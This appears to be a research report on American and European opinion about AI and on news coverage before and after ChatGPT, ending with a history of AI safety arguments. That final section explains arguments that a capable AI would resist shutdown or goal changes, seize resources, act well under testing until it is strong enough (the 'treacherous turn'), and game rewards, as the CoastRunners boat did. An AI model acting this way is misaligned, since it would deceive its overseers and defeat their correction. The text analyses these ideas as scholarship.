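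Since then, concern among under-30s has risen another 13 points, to 55%, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen 12 points, to 47%. Results for a single age group have wider margins of error than the total, but changes of that size are unlikely to be noise. Under-30s were the least concerned age group in 2023 and are now more concerned than people aged 50 to 64.

Expected job losses are an obvious possible cause of unease about AI. Pew Research Center reports that 71% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. But expecting job losses does not by itself determine how a person feels about AI. Adults aged 50 to 64 were no less likely to expect job losses in 2026 than in 2024, yet their concern about AI fell, possibly because many of them will have retired before the losses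 happen.

The cause of the later rise in concern among young people, whatever it was, came too late to explain the 2023 increase. Quoting Pew's 37% and 52% as a single five-year trend combines a sudden shift across all ages with a slower change in how concern differs between age groups.

### Other surveys that span the launch

Several other American surveys used the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The closest to Pew's is from the Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), based on polling by Morning Consult. In 2021, 48% of adults thought the positives of AI outweighed the negatives, compared with 38% in a sample of 2,200 polled on 25–27 April 2023.

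Stevens also found that about 12% of people had never heard of AI, 47% knew little about it, and a third thought they often interacted with it, all within 2 points of 2021. Americans became more negative about AI without reporting that they knew more about it or used it more. Self-reports like these are crude, because plenty of people use AI without noticing, but they are evidence against hands-on experience as the main cause of that change.

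The AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs to track attitudes to AI and its possible sentience, found a smaller shift. It questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 others in April and May 2023. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, the share agreeing that AI may be harmful rose on all three versions of the question:

- to "me personally", from 51% to 59%
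- to "people in the USA", from 65% to 70%
- to "future generations of people", from 69% to 75%

Rises of 5 to 8 points are small next to the rise Pew reported, but close to the 6-point rise between 2021 and 2023 that Pew's data show when the "equally both" group counts as concerned. An agree-or-disagree question about harm does not measure loss of excitement, so answers to it should change less than answers to Pew's question.

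Opinion on most other matters stayed the same. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 results across the two waves and found significant changes in nine. At the usual 5% threshold, four or five of the 93 would appear significant by chance even if nobody had changed their mind, so they applied a correction for multiple comparisons. The changes in perceived threat, in the belief that current AIs can think analytically, and in how much respondents had seen or read about AI remained significant. Support for banning sentient AI rose, but the increase was not significant after the correction.

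Some of the nine probably overlap, because the 93 results include both single questions and averages built from them. The later paper used a different statistical model on the same data and also found significant rises in moral concern for ten of eleven kinds of AI. Perceived threat rose in both analyses.

The AIMS and Stevens results can both be true, even though AIMS respondents reported seeing more about AI and Stevens respondents did not report knowing more. A person can read many alarming headlines about AI and still correctly say they know little about it.

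Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Americans in March 2021 and April 2023 about a computer system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Over that period, Americans became more convinced that such a system could be built. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports no significant change in whether they thought it should be built, with weak support both times. This is the only survey in the group in which belief in AI's power rose and opposition did not. It is also the weakest survey, because each wave had only about 500 people, too few to detect a small shift, and the second sample came from a different platform after Google closed its survey service between the waves.

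The largest shift was among politicians. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 elected county, town and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share expecting it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

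Local officials are older than the public and mostly men, and the question about 2100 was also the outcome measure for an experiment within the survey, so the exact levels should be treated with some caution. But the two waves were only a year apart, compared with about two years for the other surveys, which makes it easier to tell when any change happened. Hatz and colleagues do not rule out other influences in that year.

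Together, these surveys date the American shift more closely than Pew's alone. Pew found no change by mid-December 2022. Answers to Monmouth's questions on jobs and on harm versus good were still at their 2015 levels in the last week of January 2023. By late April, Stevens had recorded a 10-point drop in optimism, and AIMS found more perceived threat at around the same time. If the different questions measured the same change in mood, much of it happened between February and April 2023, two to five months after ChatGPT's launch and before the extinction statement of 30 May.

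### Why unease cannot stand in for fear of catastrophe

None of the repeated questions in these surveys is about catastrophe. Pew's is about AI "in daily life" and doesn't specify a harm. The World Risk Poll's is about whether AI will help or harm people in the respondent's country over 20 years, and the Eurobarometer's are about jobs and working beside a robot.

When surveys list particular harms, the ones people expect most are fairly ordinary. Of the local officials, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 64% expected weaker data security. AIMS included a question about extinction only in 2023, in a separate sample, so it can't show a trend. In that sample, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 75% in the main survey thought it may harm future generations, so the broader question greatly overstates the specific fear.

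The two kinds of worry also move separately. In Monmouth's polls, fear for human existence rose by 11 points while expectations about jobs stayed flat. YouGov's figure for concern about AI ending the human race later fell by 10 points, between April 2023 and late 2024, while Pew's measure of general concern settled at just over half.

General unease about AI and fear of extinction from it may not be concentrated in the same age groups. In Pew's 2023 survey, general concern was lowest among adults under 30, at 42%, and highest among those aged 65 and over, at 61%. YouGov's April 2023 poll on extinction found more concern among younger adults than older ones. Monmouth's poll did not, so part of the reversal probably comes from how the firms recruited respondents. Still, a researcher who used Pew's series as a proxy for fear of extinction would have misidentified the most worried age group in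 YouGov's data.

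## News coverage of AI before and after ChatGPT

Much of the rise in Americans' unease about AI came between February and April 2023, when more people had heard of chatbots than had used one, so news coverage is the first possible cause to examine. Coverage grew in two waves. The first began in late 2009 and seems to have peaked around 2018. The second followed ChatGPT's launch, and within six months the number of articles about AI on popular news sites had risen more than sixfold. Journalists also wrote more about danger after the launch, but that change was much smaller than the growth in volume, and little of the coverage was about human extinction.

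### Volume and tone

News can raise concern about AI by making the subject familiar. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) explains agenda-setting theory, which holds that the press has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they conclude. The paper cites Swedish research in which issues that got more coverage came to seem more important to the public over time. Issues low on the news agenda showed no such effect, which may matter here because AI was a minor news subject for most of the years before ChatGPT.

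News can also raise concern by linking AI to danger. A person who thought of AI as a chess program may become more concerned after reading that AI helps criminals or could escape human control.

A simple count of alarming articles mixes the two effects together, because

alarming articles = all articles about AI × the share of them that are alarming

If news outlets publish ten times as many stories about AI and the same share of them are alarming, the number of alarming stories also rises tenfold. Someone who skims the general news would then come across ten times as many of them, even though someone who reads only about AI would see the same mix of stories as before.

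The volume and tone of coverage can move in opposite directions. *Contending Frames*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles describing AI as a race between rivals kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

### The New York Times from 1986 to 2016

The longest detailed record comes from Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They gathered every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million, and kept the 8,000-plus paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They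 also ticked any specific hopes and concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or humans losing control of AI.

Fast and Horvitz dropped the irrelevant paragraphs and grouped the rest by article. They divided each year's count by the total number of articles in the newspaper that year, so that an increase in total articles would not look like growing interest in AI.

AI's share of the newspaper's coverage fell in the late 1980s, when the technology was falling short of what had been promised, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. Language models cannot have been the reason, since GPT-2 was released more than nine years later.

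Over the thirty years, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles mentioning loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level, and the share mentioning harm to jobs rose sharply in the last few years of the period. Hopes for healthcare and education also grew, while complaints that the field was making too little progress became less common. Journalists seem to have come to treat AI as more consequential, in both good and bad ways.

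The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control that workers found in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. One worker's vote was enough to attach a label. Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two votes would have removed all the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If loss of control had a similar error rate, about one label in five was wrong. Random errors would not create an upward trend by themselves, but they make the exact size of the increase unreliable.

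To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz used the labelled paragraphs to train a program to recognise talk of losing control. They ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" on the discussion site Reddit. In a sample of 100 flagged posts, about 80% were flagged correctly. The share of posts flagged followed much the same trend as in the newspaper, which is decent evidence that the worry was spreading among people who discussed AI online. However, the Reddit data can't be used to check the comparison with the 1980s, and people who post about AI are not very typical of the public.

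In Monmouth's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more good than harm fell by nearly half between 1987 and 2015, although the New York Times published more optimistic than pessimistic articles about AI throughout that period. This suggests that readers did not simply adopt the newspaper's tone. However, most Americans do not read the Times, and they may have learned more about AI from films than from any newspaper.

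### From 2016 to ChatGPT

Austrian coverage also grew, somewhat later. Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, took a random sample from about 45,000 Austrian news items that mentioned robots, algorithms, automation or AI between 1991 and 2018. They coded the 1,176 items in which one of these was a real topic. Almost three-quarters of the items about AI came from 2016 to 2018, and almost 40% came from 2018 alone.

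The tone was again favourable. About 44% of the items were positive or fairly positive and 17% were negative or fairly negative, a ratio of 2.6 to 1, which is close to what Fast and Horvitz found. But from 2015 onwards around half of the items mentioned some risk, compared with 39% over the whole period. Loss of human autonomy and control was the fourth most common risk, after faulty technology, job losses and ethical objections, and appeared in about 7% of all items.

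These results cast mild doubt on Gnambs and Appel's suggestion that news features about robots replacing workers made Europeans less comfortable with robots. In Austria, stories about robots were more favourable than stories about algorithms, AI or automation in general, and fewer than a third mentioned any risk. But Austria is one small country, and the tone figures cover nearly three decades.

The first wave of AI news coverage probably ended in 2018. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites earlier research that found AI reporting in four American and British outlets peaked that year and then declined. OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 during the decline, and neither brought coverage back to its peak. Worldwide opinion about AI also hardly changed between 2019 and 2021. The early language models therefore look like a poor explanation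 for public worry before ChatGPT, even counting the news about them.

Researchers disagree about how the tone changed during the first wave. Ryazanov and colleagues report that the research on the four outlets found sentiment growing gradually more negative through the 2010s. Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in New York Times coverage from 1956 to 2018, or in a broad sample of news from three months of 2017 and 2018. Both findings can be right, because coverage that starts out very favourable can become less so for years before criticism outweighs praise. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and, according to Brantner and Saurwein, found that benefits were more prominent than risks.

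Coverage may have been favourable partly because journalists relied on companies for stories. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. Most articles dealt with industry concerns, industry supplied more sources than any other group, and reporters often amplified companies' claims about what AI could do.

### The six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch

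Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. They left out subscription sites such as the New York Times, which much of the earlier research relied on, so their sample is probably closer to what most people read. After removing duplicates, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from the six months before and the six months after 30 November 2022.

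The paper's abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the text reports a more than sixfold rise in the number of articles. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before ChatGPT to 842 after, a ratio of 6.4, so this report uses the sixfold figure.

The researchers measured tone with semantic frames, the kinds of situation that words bring to mind. For example, the verb "warned" evokes the frame *Warning*, which has a speaker and a topic. A program labelled the frames in every sentence that mentioned AI. They then chose the frames related to danger, including risk, weapons, crime and deception, and counted the articles with at least one of them.

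| Ryazanov and colleagues, 18 news sites | Six months before launch | Six months after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 |
| Share with a danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.19 |
| Articles with a danger-related frame, per month | 50 | 377 | 7.6 |
| Articles without one, per month | 82 | 465 | 5.7 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. For danger-related articles, the calculation is 6.4 × 1.19 ≈ 7.6.

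On a logarithmic scale, the greater volume of AI coverage accounts for about nine-tenths of the growth in danger-related articles. If the share of articles with danger-related language had stayed at 37.7%, the extra coverage alone would have produced 317 danger-related articles a month, compared with 59 if only the tone had changed and the volume had stayed at 132 articles. Articles without such language multiplied almost sixfold, so people who saw a greater number of frightening stories about AI also saw many more ordinary ones.

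The danger measure, however, would also count an article about AI helping the police to catch thieves, so two of the researchers read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. The share with AI as the source roughly doubled after the launch, from 35% to 64% by one researcher's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Danger-related frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames in the text about AI.

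Multiplying 1.24 by 2 gives a change in tone by a factor of about 2.5, well above the 1.19 in the table. The amount of text about AI, counted in frames, grew 7.6-fold over the same period. On this stricter measure, statements presenting AI as a danger increased roughly nineteenfold. Volume still accounts for most of that growth, about 70%, but the change in tone was larger than the article counts suggest. This estimate depends on two small samples of sentences.

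The new coverage also reached people who had previously seen little about AI. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample, and 3.5% of those on the news aggregator MSN, were published before the launch. On the Indian sites, coverage grew about tenfold. If repeated exposure makes a subject seem important, the new coverage could have changed these audiences' views the most.

On every site, at least a quarter of the AI articles published after ChatGPT's launch didn't mention it. That comes to at least 210 articles a month, compared with 132 AI articles a month in total before the launch. Perhaps editors who became interested in AI because of ChatGPT commissioned other stories about AI, or perhaps other events deserved coverage anyway. Ryazanov and colleagues think ChatGPT almost certainly caused the surge in coverage, though they acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes.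 Their later period also includes the release of GPT-4 and the open letter of March 2023, which may have contributed to the surge.

The collection method could explain some of the growth. The researchers found articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so understate coverage in the earlier months. But two researchers using a separate news database found a similar 5.2-fold increase in ten newspapers. Only one of those newspapers, the Guardian, was also among the 18 sites.

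### Which dangers grew

Talk of warnings grew fastest. The *Warning* frame appeared 37 times in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 845 times in the six months after, a threefold increase after adjusting for the greater amount of text. Words for risky situations became almost twice as common. The researchers could not explain why general talk of "problems" became less common.

Ryazanov and colleagues read the sampled sentences and traced much of the darker tone to particular uses of AI, especially fraud and abuse. Journalists already wrote about faked videos before ChatGPT. Afterwards they also covered email scams, cheating in exams and harm to the mental health of chatbot users.

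Sentences that mentioned the "risks" or "dangers" of AI without further explanation also rose from 13% to 28% of the danger-related sample by one researcher's count, and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Readers could take such sentences to be about anything from scams to the end of the world. This may help explain how coverage mainly about everyday harms could have raised fears of extinction, though nobody in these studies asked readers what they had understood.

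### Headlines in ten newspapers

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examined 1,682 headlines about AI from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 1,409 in the six months after.

Their monthly figures show a gradual rise, from 44 AI headlines across the ten newspapers in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023, with an increase every month. Almost a third of all the headlines after the launch came in May. This pattern fits the American polls, which found no change in concern in mid-December but a clear change by the following spring. The coverage and the polls would fit equally well if some other development in those months had driven both the coverage and the concern.

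To measure tone, Sanguinetti and Palomo built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of each headline. A headline scored higher if, for instance, it presented AI as acting on its own, described it with a verb normally used for people, referred to an uncertain future or mentioned a threat such as machines replacing people. The index rose by 10.6% overall after ChatGPT's launch, but it fell by 6.8% in the national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones.

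The 61% rise for regional newspapers probably exaggerates how much any one of them changed. The index rose by between 16% and 59% in the four regional newspapers whose results Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss, and the fifth published few articles. Part of the 61% must have come from a change in each newspaper's share of the AI headlines. Judging by the growth rates, the Spanish newspaper *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the least anxious headlines of all ten newspapers, supplied roughly three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT's launch and only a third afterwards. The *Manchester Evening News*, which had the most anxious headlines, increased its AI coverage 27-fold.

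The index also includes features that have little to do with fear, such as how easy a headline is to read. In the national newspapers, most of the features that increased were associated with attracting clicks. In a simpler analysis of positive and negative wording, positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59% after the launch, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

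Coverage was also favourable in a much larger collection. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, used a program to classify 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published between January 2018 and November 2023. It rated 66% as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves 6% negative. Two press-release services supplied about 12% of the articles, which must have made the collection more positive than the news most people read. Articles about regulation and security made up 16% of the collection. They were less positive than articles on the other main topics and often leaned negative.

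Coverage could therefore be positive on average and still spread alarm. If 6% of articles remain negative while the total number grows sixfold, people will see six times as many negative articles. They may well remember a story about a dangerous machine for longer than one about a new product for marketing departments.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction

The nearest available measure of extinction coverage around ChatGPT's launch is how often journalists mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. Fears of extinction generally concern systems at least that capable. Ryazanov and colleagues found that 15 articles mentioned AGI before the launch and 100 did after it. AGI's share of AI coverage stayed at about 1.9%, but general readers could come across nearly seven times as many articles that mentioned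 it. An article can discuss extinction without using the term, so the share discussing extinction may be higher.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked directly for existential risk in 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported some harm and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

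| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related harm, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Harm to people's thinking, emotions or creativity | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, including abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
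| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the AI articles the researchers collected. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o often categorized harms differently from human readers, and because the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified. They also give a single share for the whole period, so their results cannot show whether existential risk got more attention after ChatGPT.

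*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, covered six countries and used a different list of risks. In it, 20% of American articles reporting a harm fell into a category for unsafe or failing AI systems. That category also includes ordinary faults, such as chatbots with weak safeguards, so the 20% does not measure how much of the coverage was about extinction.

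Opinion articles gave long-term dangers more space. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023. Eleven centred on long-term risk, which included hypothetical as well as existential threats, and 31 on short-term risk. Both kinds became more common after ChatGPT, but pieces on short-term risk increased more. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces on long-term risk, and the computer scientists in the sample wrote none of them. In a country the size of Sweden, a few persistent authors can account for much of what people read in newspapers about extinction.

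Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. But in YouGov's American polls, concern that AI will end humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and stayed about the same among conservatives. If people simply adopted the fears of the news they preferred, conservatives should have become the more worried group.

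## What AI safety researchers argued before language models

The fear of extinction in some of that news coverage came from an argument that a few specialists had worked out by 2014, five years before GPT-2. The argument is about machines that make plans to reach a goal, and it doesn't assume they can write or converse.

### The early texts

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes this line as an early statement of existential risk. Wiener didn't explain in detail how machines would get that far, but the British statistician I. J. Good offered a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities,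 so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it (quoted in Wilks's 2019 lecture slides on the dangers of AI). Later safety researchers worked on how to meet that condition, but Good gave it only half a sentence. He opened the paper, which was not a warning overall, by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early (quoted in Gizmodo). By 1998, according to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction".

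The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, began to study Good's proviso as a subject of its own. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out at book length how to build an AI that benefits people, and limited the problem to systems capable of "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". In one example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem, killing humanity as a side effect.

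Hardly anyone else was writing about catastrophic risk from AI. In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) reported finding "no existing major works to cite" on the subject, forty years after Good's paper.

The next major text was *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. In it, Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. Even a chess-playing robot would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire more resources, because both would help it win at chess. He called these tendencies drives and expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

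### The argument step by step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into two explicit claims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way (the instrumental convergence thesis). Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, put the whole case into seven pages. It runs roughly as follows:

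1. Somebody builds a system much better than people at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.
2. Its intelligence does not determine its goal, so it will not become kind merely by becoming clever.
3. The goal its builders give it leaves out something people care about, because nobody knows how to write all of that down.
4. Whatever the goal is, the system can achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged, improving itself and gathering resources.
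5. People need some of those resources and may try to correct the system, so it has reason to take the resources and stop the people.

The fourth step carries most of the weight, and a little algebra shows why it doesn't depend on what the goal is. Suppose the system puts a value V on achieving its goal, and expects to succeed with probability p if it keeps running and q if people switch it off. Resisting them costs it c. Then it does better by resisting whenever

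(p − q) × V > c

V can be the value of a cure for cancer or of an accurate count of the sand grains on a beach. In either case, if being switched off makes success less likely and the drawbacks of resisting are small enough, the system gains by resisting. The same inequality applies to attempts to change the system's goal, because a system with a new goal will stop working on the old one.

The danger would be greater if AI improved quickly. If a system could improve its own design, or if plenty of cheap computing power were already available when someone found the right software, it could go from human level to far beyond it before anyone corrected a mistake in its goals. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added that good behaviour during testing would prove little, because a weak system with a bad goal would gain by cooperating until it was strong enough not to need to. Bostrom called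 this change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible. Bostrom says it does not imply that every combination is easy to build, and for the same reason it cannot show that developers are likely to build a dangerous one. Whether they are likely to do so depends on the third step, a claim about engineering. Bostrom also lists cases where an agent would willingly change its own goals, for instance so that others can trust it in a bargain.

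Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer several objections. The most practical is that people could keep a dangerous AI off the internet. They reply that confining the AI means trying to outwit something more intelligent than humans, and that even if one team succeeds, a less careful team will probably be close behind. The second reply seems stronger because it holds even if confinement works perfectly.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tried to break the argument at the fourth step. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those are. Suppose a household robot is considering an action that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. If it simply acts, the expected value is the average, +10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves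 the owner free to switch it off, the owner will stop it in the 40% of cases where the value is negative. The other 60% are worth +30 on average, so the expected value is

0.6 × 30 = +18

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, but only while it is uncertain about its owner's preferences and the owner is a decent judge of the action. A robot that is sure of those preferences gains nothing by letting the owner decide, and one with an error-prone owner may do better to ignore the switch.

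Neither the five steps nor Russell's remedy involves language, which comes up only in passing elsewhere in the literature. Bostrom mentions ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as an example of the "very dumb systems" in which people wrongly see a mind. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft lists superhuman persuasion among the abilities that people forget when they picture a clever machine. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask whether researchers could build an AI that answers questions without having the dangerous capacities of a superintelligent agent, which means that in 2014 something like a very capable chatbot was a candidate for the safe design.

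### The Asilomar panel of 2009

Most AI researchers who considered the argument before 2010 did not accept it. In 2008 the president of the AAAI, the field's main professional society, convened a panel on AI's long-term future, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included many leading academics but nobody from the Singularity Institute.

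The chairs' interim report from the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One group wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panelists still agreed that more research into understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". They also worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI, for instance in malware that learned about its victims. The pace of AI progress did not alarm them, and researchers at the time openly called it somewhat disappointing.

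The panel took up loss of control partly because the public was already worried about it. Horvitz and Selman trace the fear to novels, films and futurists, and report that some panelists saw concern growing among the general population. So in 2009, if anything, the public's worry was influencing the scientists. This helps explain why Monmouth found so many Americans already worried about human existence in 2015. A few dozen specialists can't have persuaded that many people, who had been seeing the same idea in films for decades. The specialists contributed an argument that serious people could examine and repeat.

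Although the panel's members were sceptics, they may also have added to concern about AI risk by giving the subject some early publicity. Their meeting led to the front-page story that preceded the New York Times' surge in AI coverage.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalls that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He reports that sentiment had since changed among a good fraction of AI researchers. The main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers already had programs that could plan and reason, but had built them assuming that something else would supply the perception. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, now supplied it.

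Selman still lists the deeper meaning of language among the "important unknowns". The example is a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader has to work out whether "it" is the ball or the table. In about 2014, a system that could reliably answer such questions was still only a hope. Language models therefore played no part in the first change of heart among AI researchers.

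### A cleaning robot and a boat race

After *Superintelligence*, some researchers turned to problems that engineers could study on existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that researchers need not invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that extreme scenarios tended to produce imprecise speculation. It used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of failure. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or switch off its own camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It might throw away a phone because nobody had time to check its decisions. It might also try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or clean a factory floor the way it learned to clean an office.

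An obvious way to protect the vase is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The designer subtracts from the robot's reward a measure of how much the office differs from its starting state. But this penalty applies whenever *anyone* changes the office, so the robot has reason to stop people from moving the furniture. A better penalty compares the office with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

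*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned problems like these into small computer games. In one, an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal and can push a box out of its way. The box gets stuck if the agent pushes it against a wall or into a corner. The researchers scored the agent with a second function that subtracted 5 points for the wall and 10 for the corner, to measure the gap between what they rewarded and what they wanted.

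The best-known example from the period arose by accident when OpenAI was training agents to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

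The designers had used the targets as a stand-in for progress, and Google DeepMind (2020) explains why such a stand-in fails. Extra rewards along the way can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. In that form, roughly, a player gains points for moving to a better position and loses the same number for moving back, so a full circle gains no points. The targets in the lagoon gave points on every lap. The agent had learned well, finding the best answer to the problem its designers had actually set.

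The boat is good evidence for the third step of the argument, that people specify goals badly, but no evidence for the fourth and fifth. The agent did not protect itself from its programmers or gather anything except points, and it could not have known that it had programmers. The same is true of the box-pushing agent. Before 2020, the case that AI would seek resources and resist correction was based on reasoning about what a capable planner would do, and there were hardly any experiments on systems capable of either.

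### Institutes, money and recruits

The field was tiny until the mid-2010s. Muehlhauser and Bostrom named two institutes as working most directly on the problem. Muehlhauser ran one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (formerly the Singularity Institute), and Bostrom ran the other, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Concrete Problems*, published in 2016, had six authors, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

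Larger sums arrived at about the same time. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, announced grants of about $7 million for 37 research projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends the fortune of a Facebook co-founder, contributed about $1.2 million. It followed this in 2016 with about $5.6 million to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and in 2017 with $30 million for OpenAI, more than four times the whole 2015 round. (OpenAI was also building the technology, so only part of that grant counts as spending on safety.)

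This growth overlaps with the early rise in British support for an AI contingency plan. But few members of the public read AI safety papers, so any influence the field had on them must have come through journalists and public figures.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the field sustained itself. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and found that the community's members shared moral convictions as well as technical interests. Many joined through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or longtermism, the view that the far future deserves much more weight than it gets. The paper opens with an invented but recognisable recruit, a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the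 forums and ends up building language models at a technology company.

This kind of recruitment finds committed people quickly, but it also selects for people who already agree, so the field's internal consensus is weaker evidence than the same consensus would be among people who weren't selected this way. Researchers in AI ethics, who work on documented harms of existing systems, mostly formed a separate community, and observers often describe the two as opponents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, a definition that would include both communities. They find this definition in tension with how safety researchers tend to talk about their field, which prioritizes catastrophes from future systems and treats bias and privacy as marginal.

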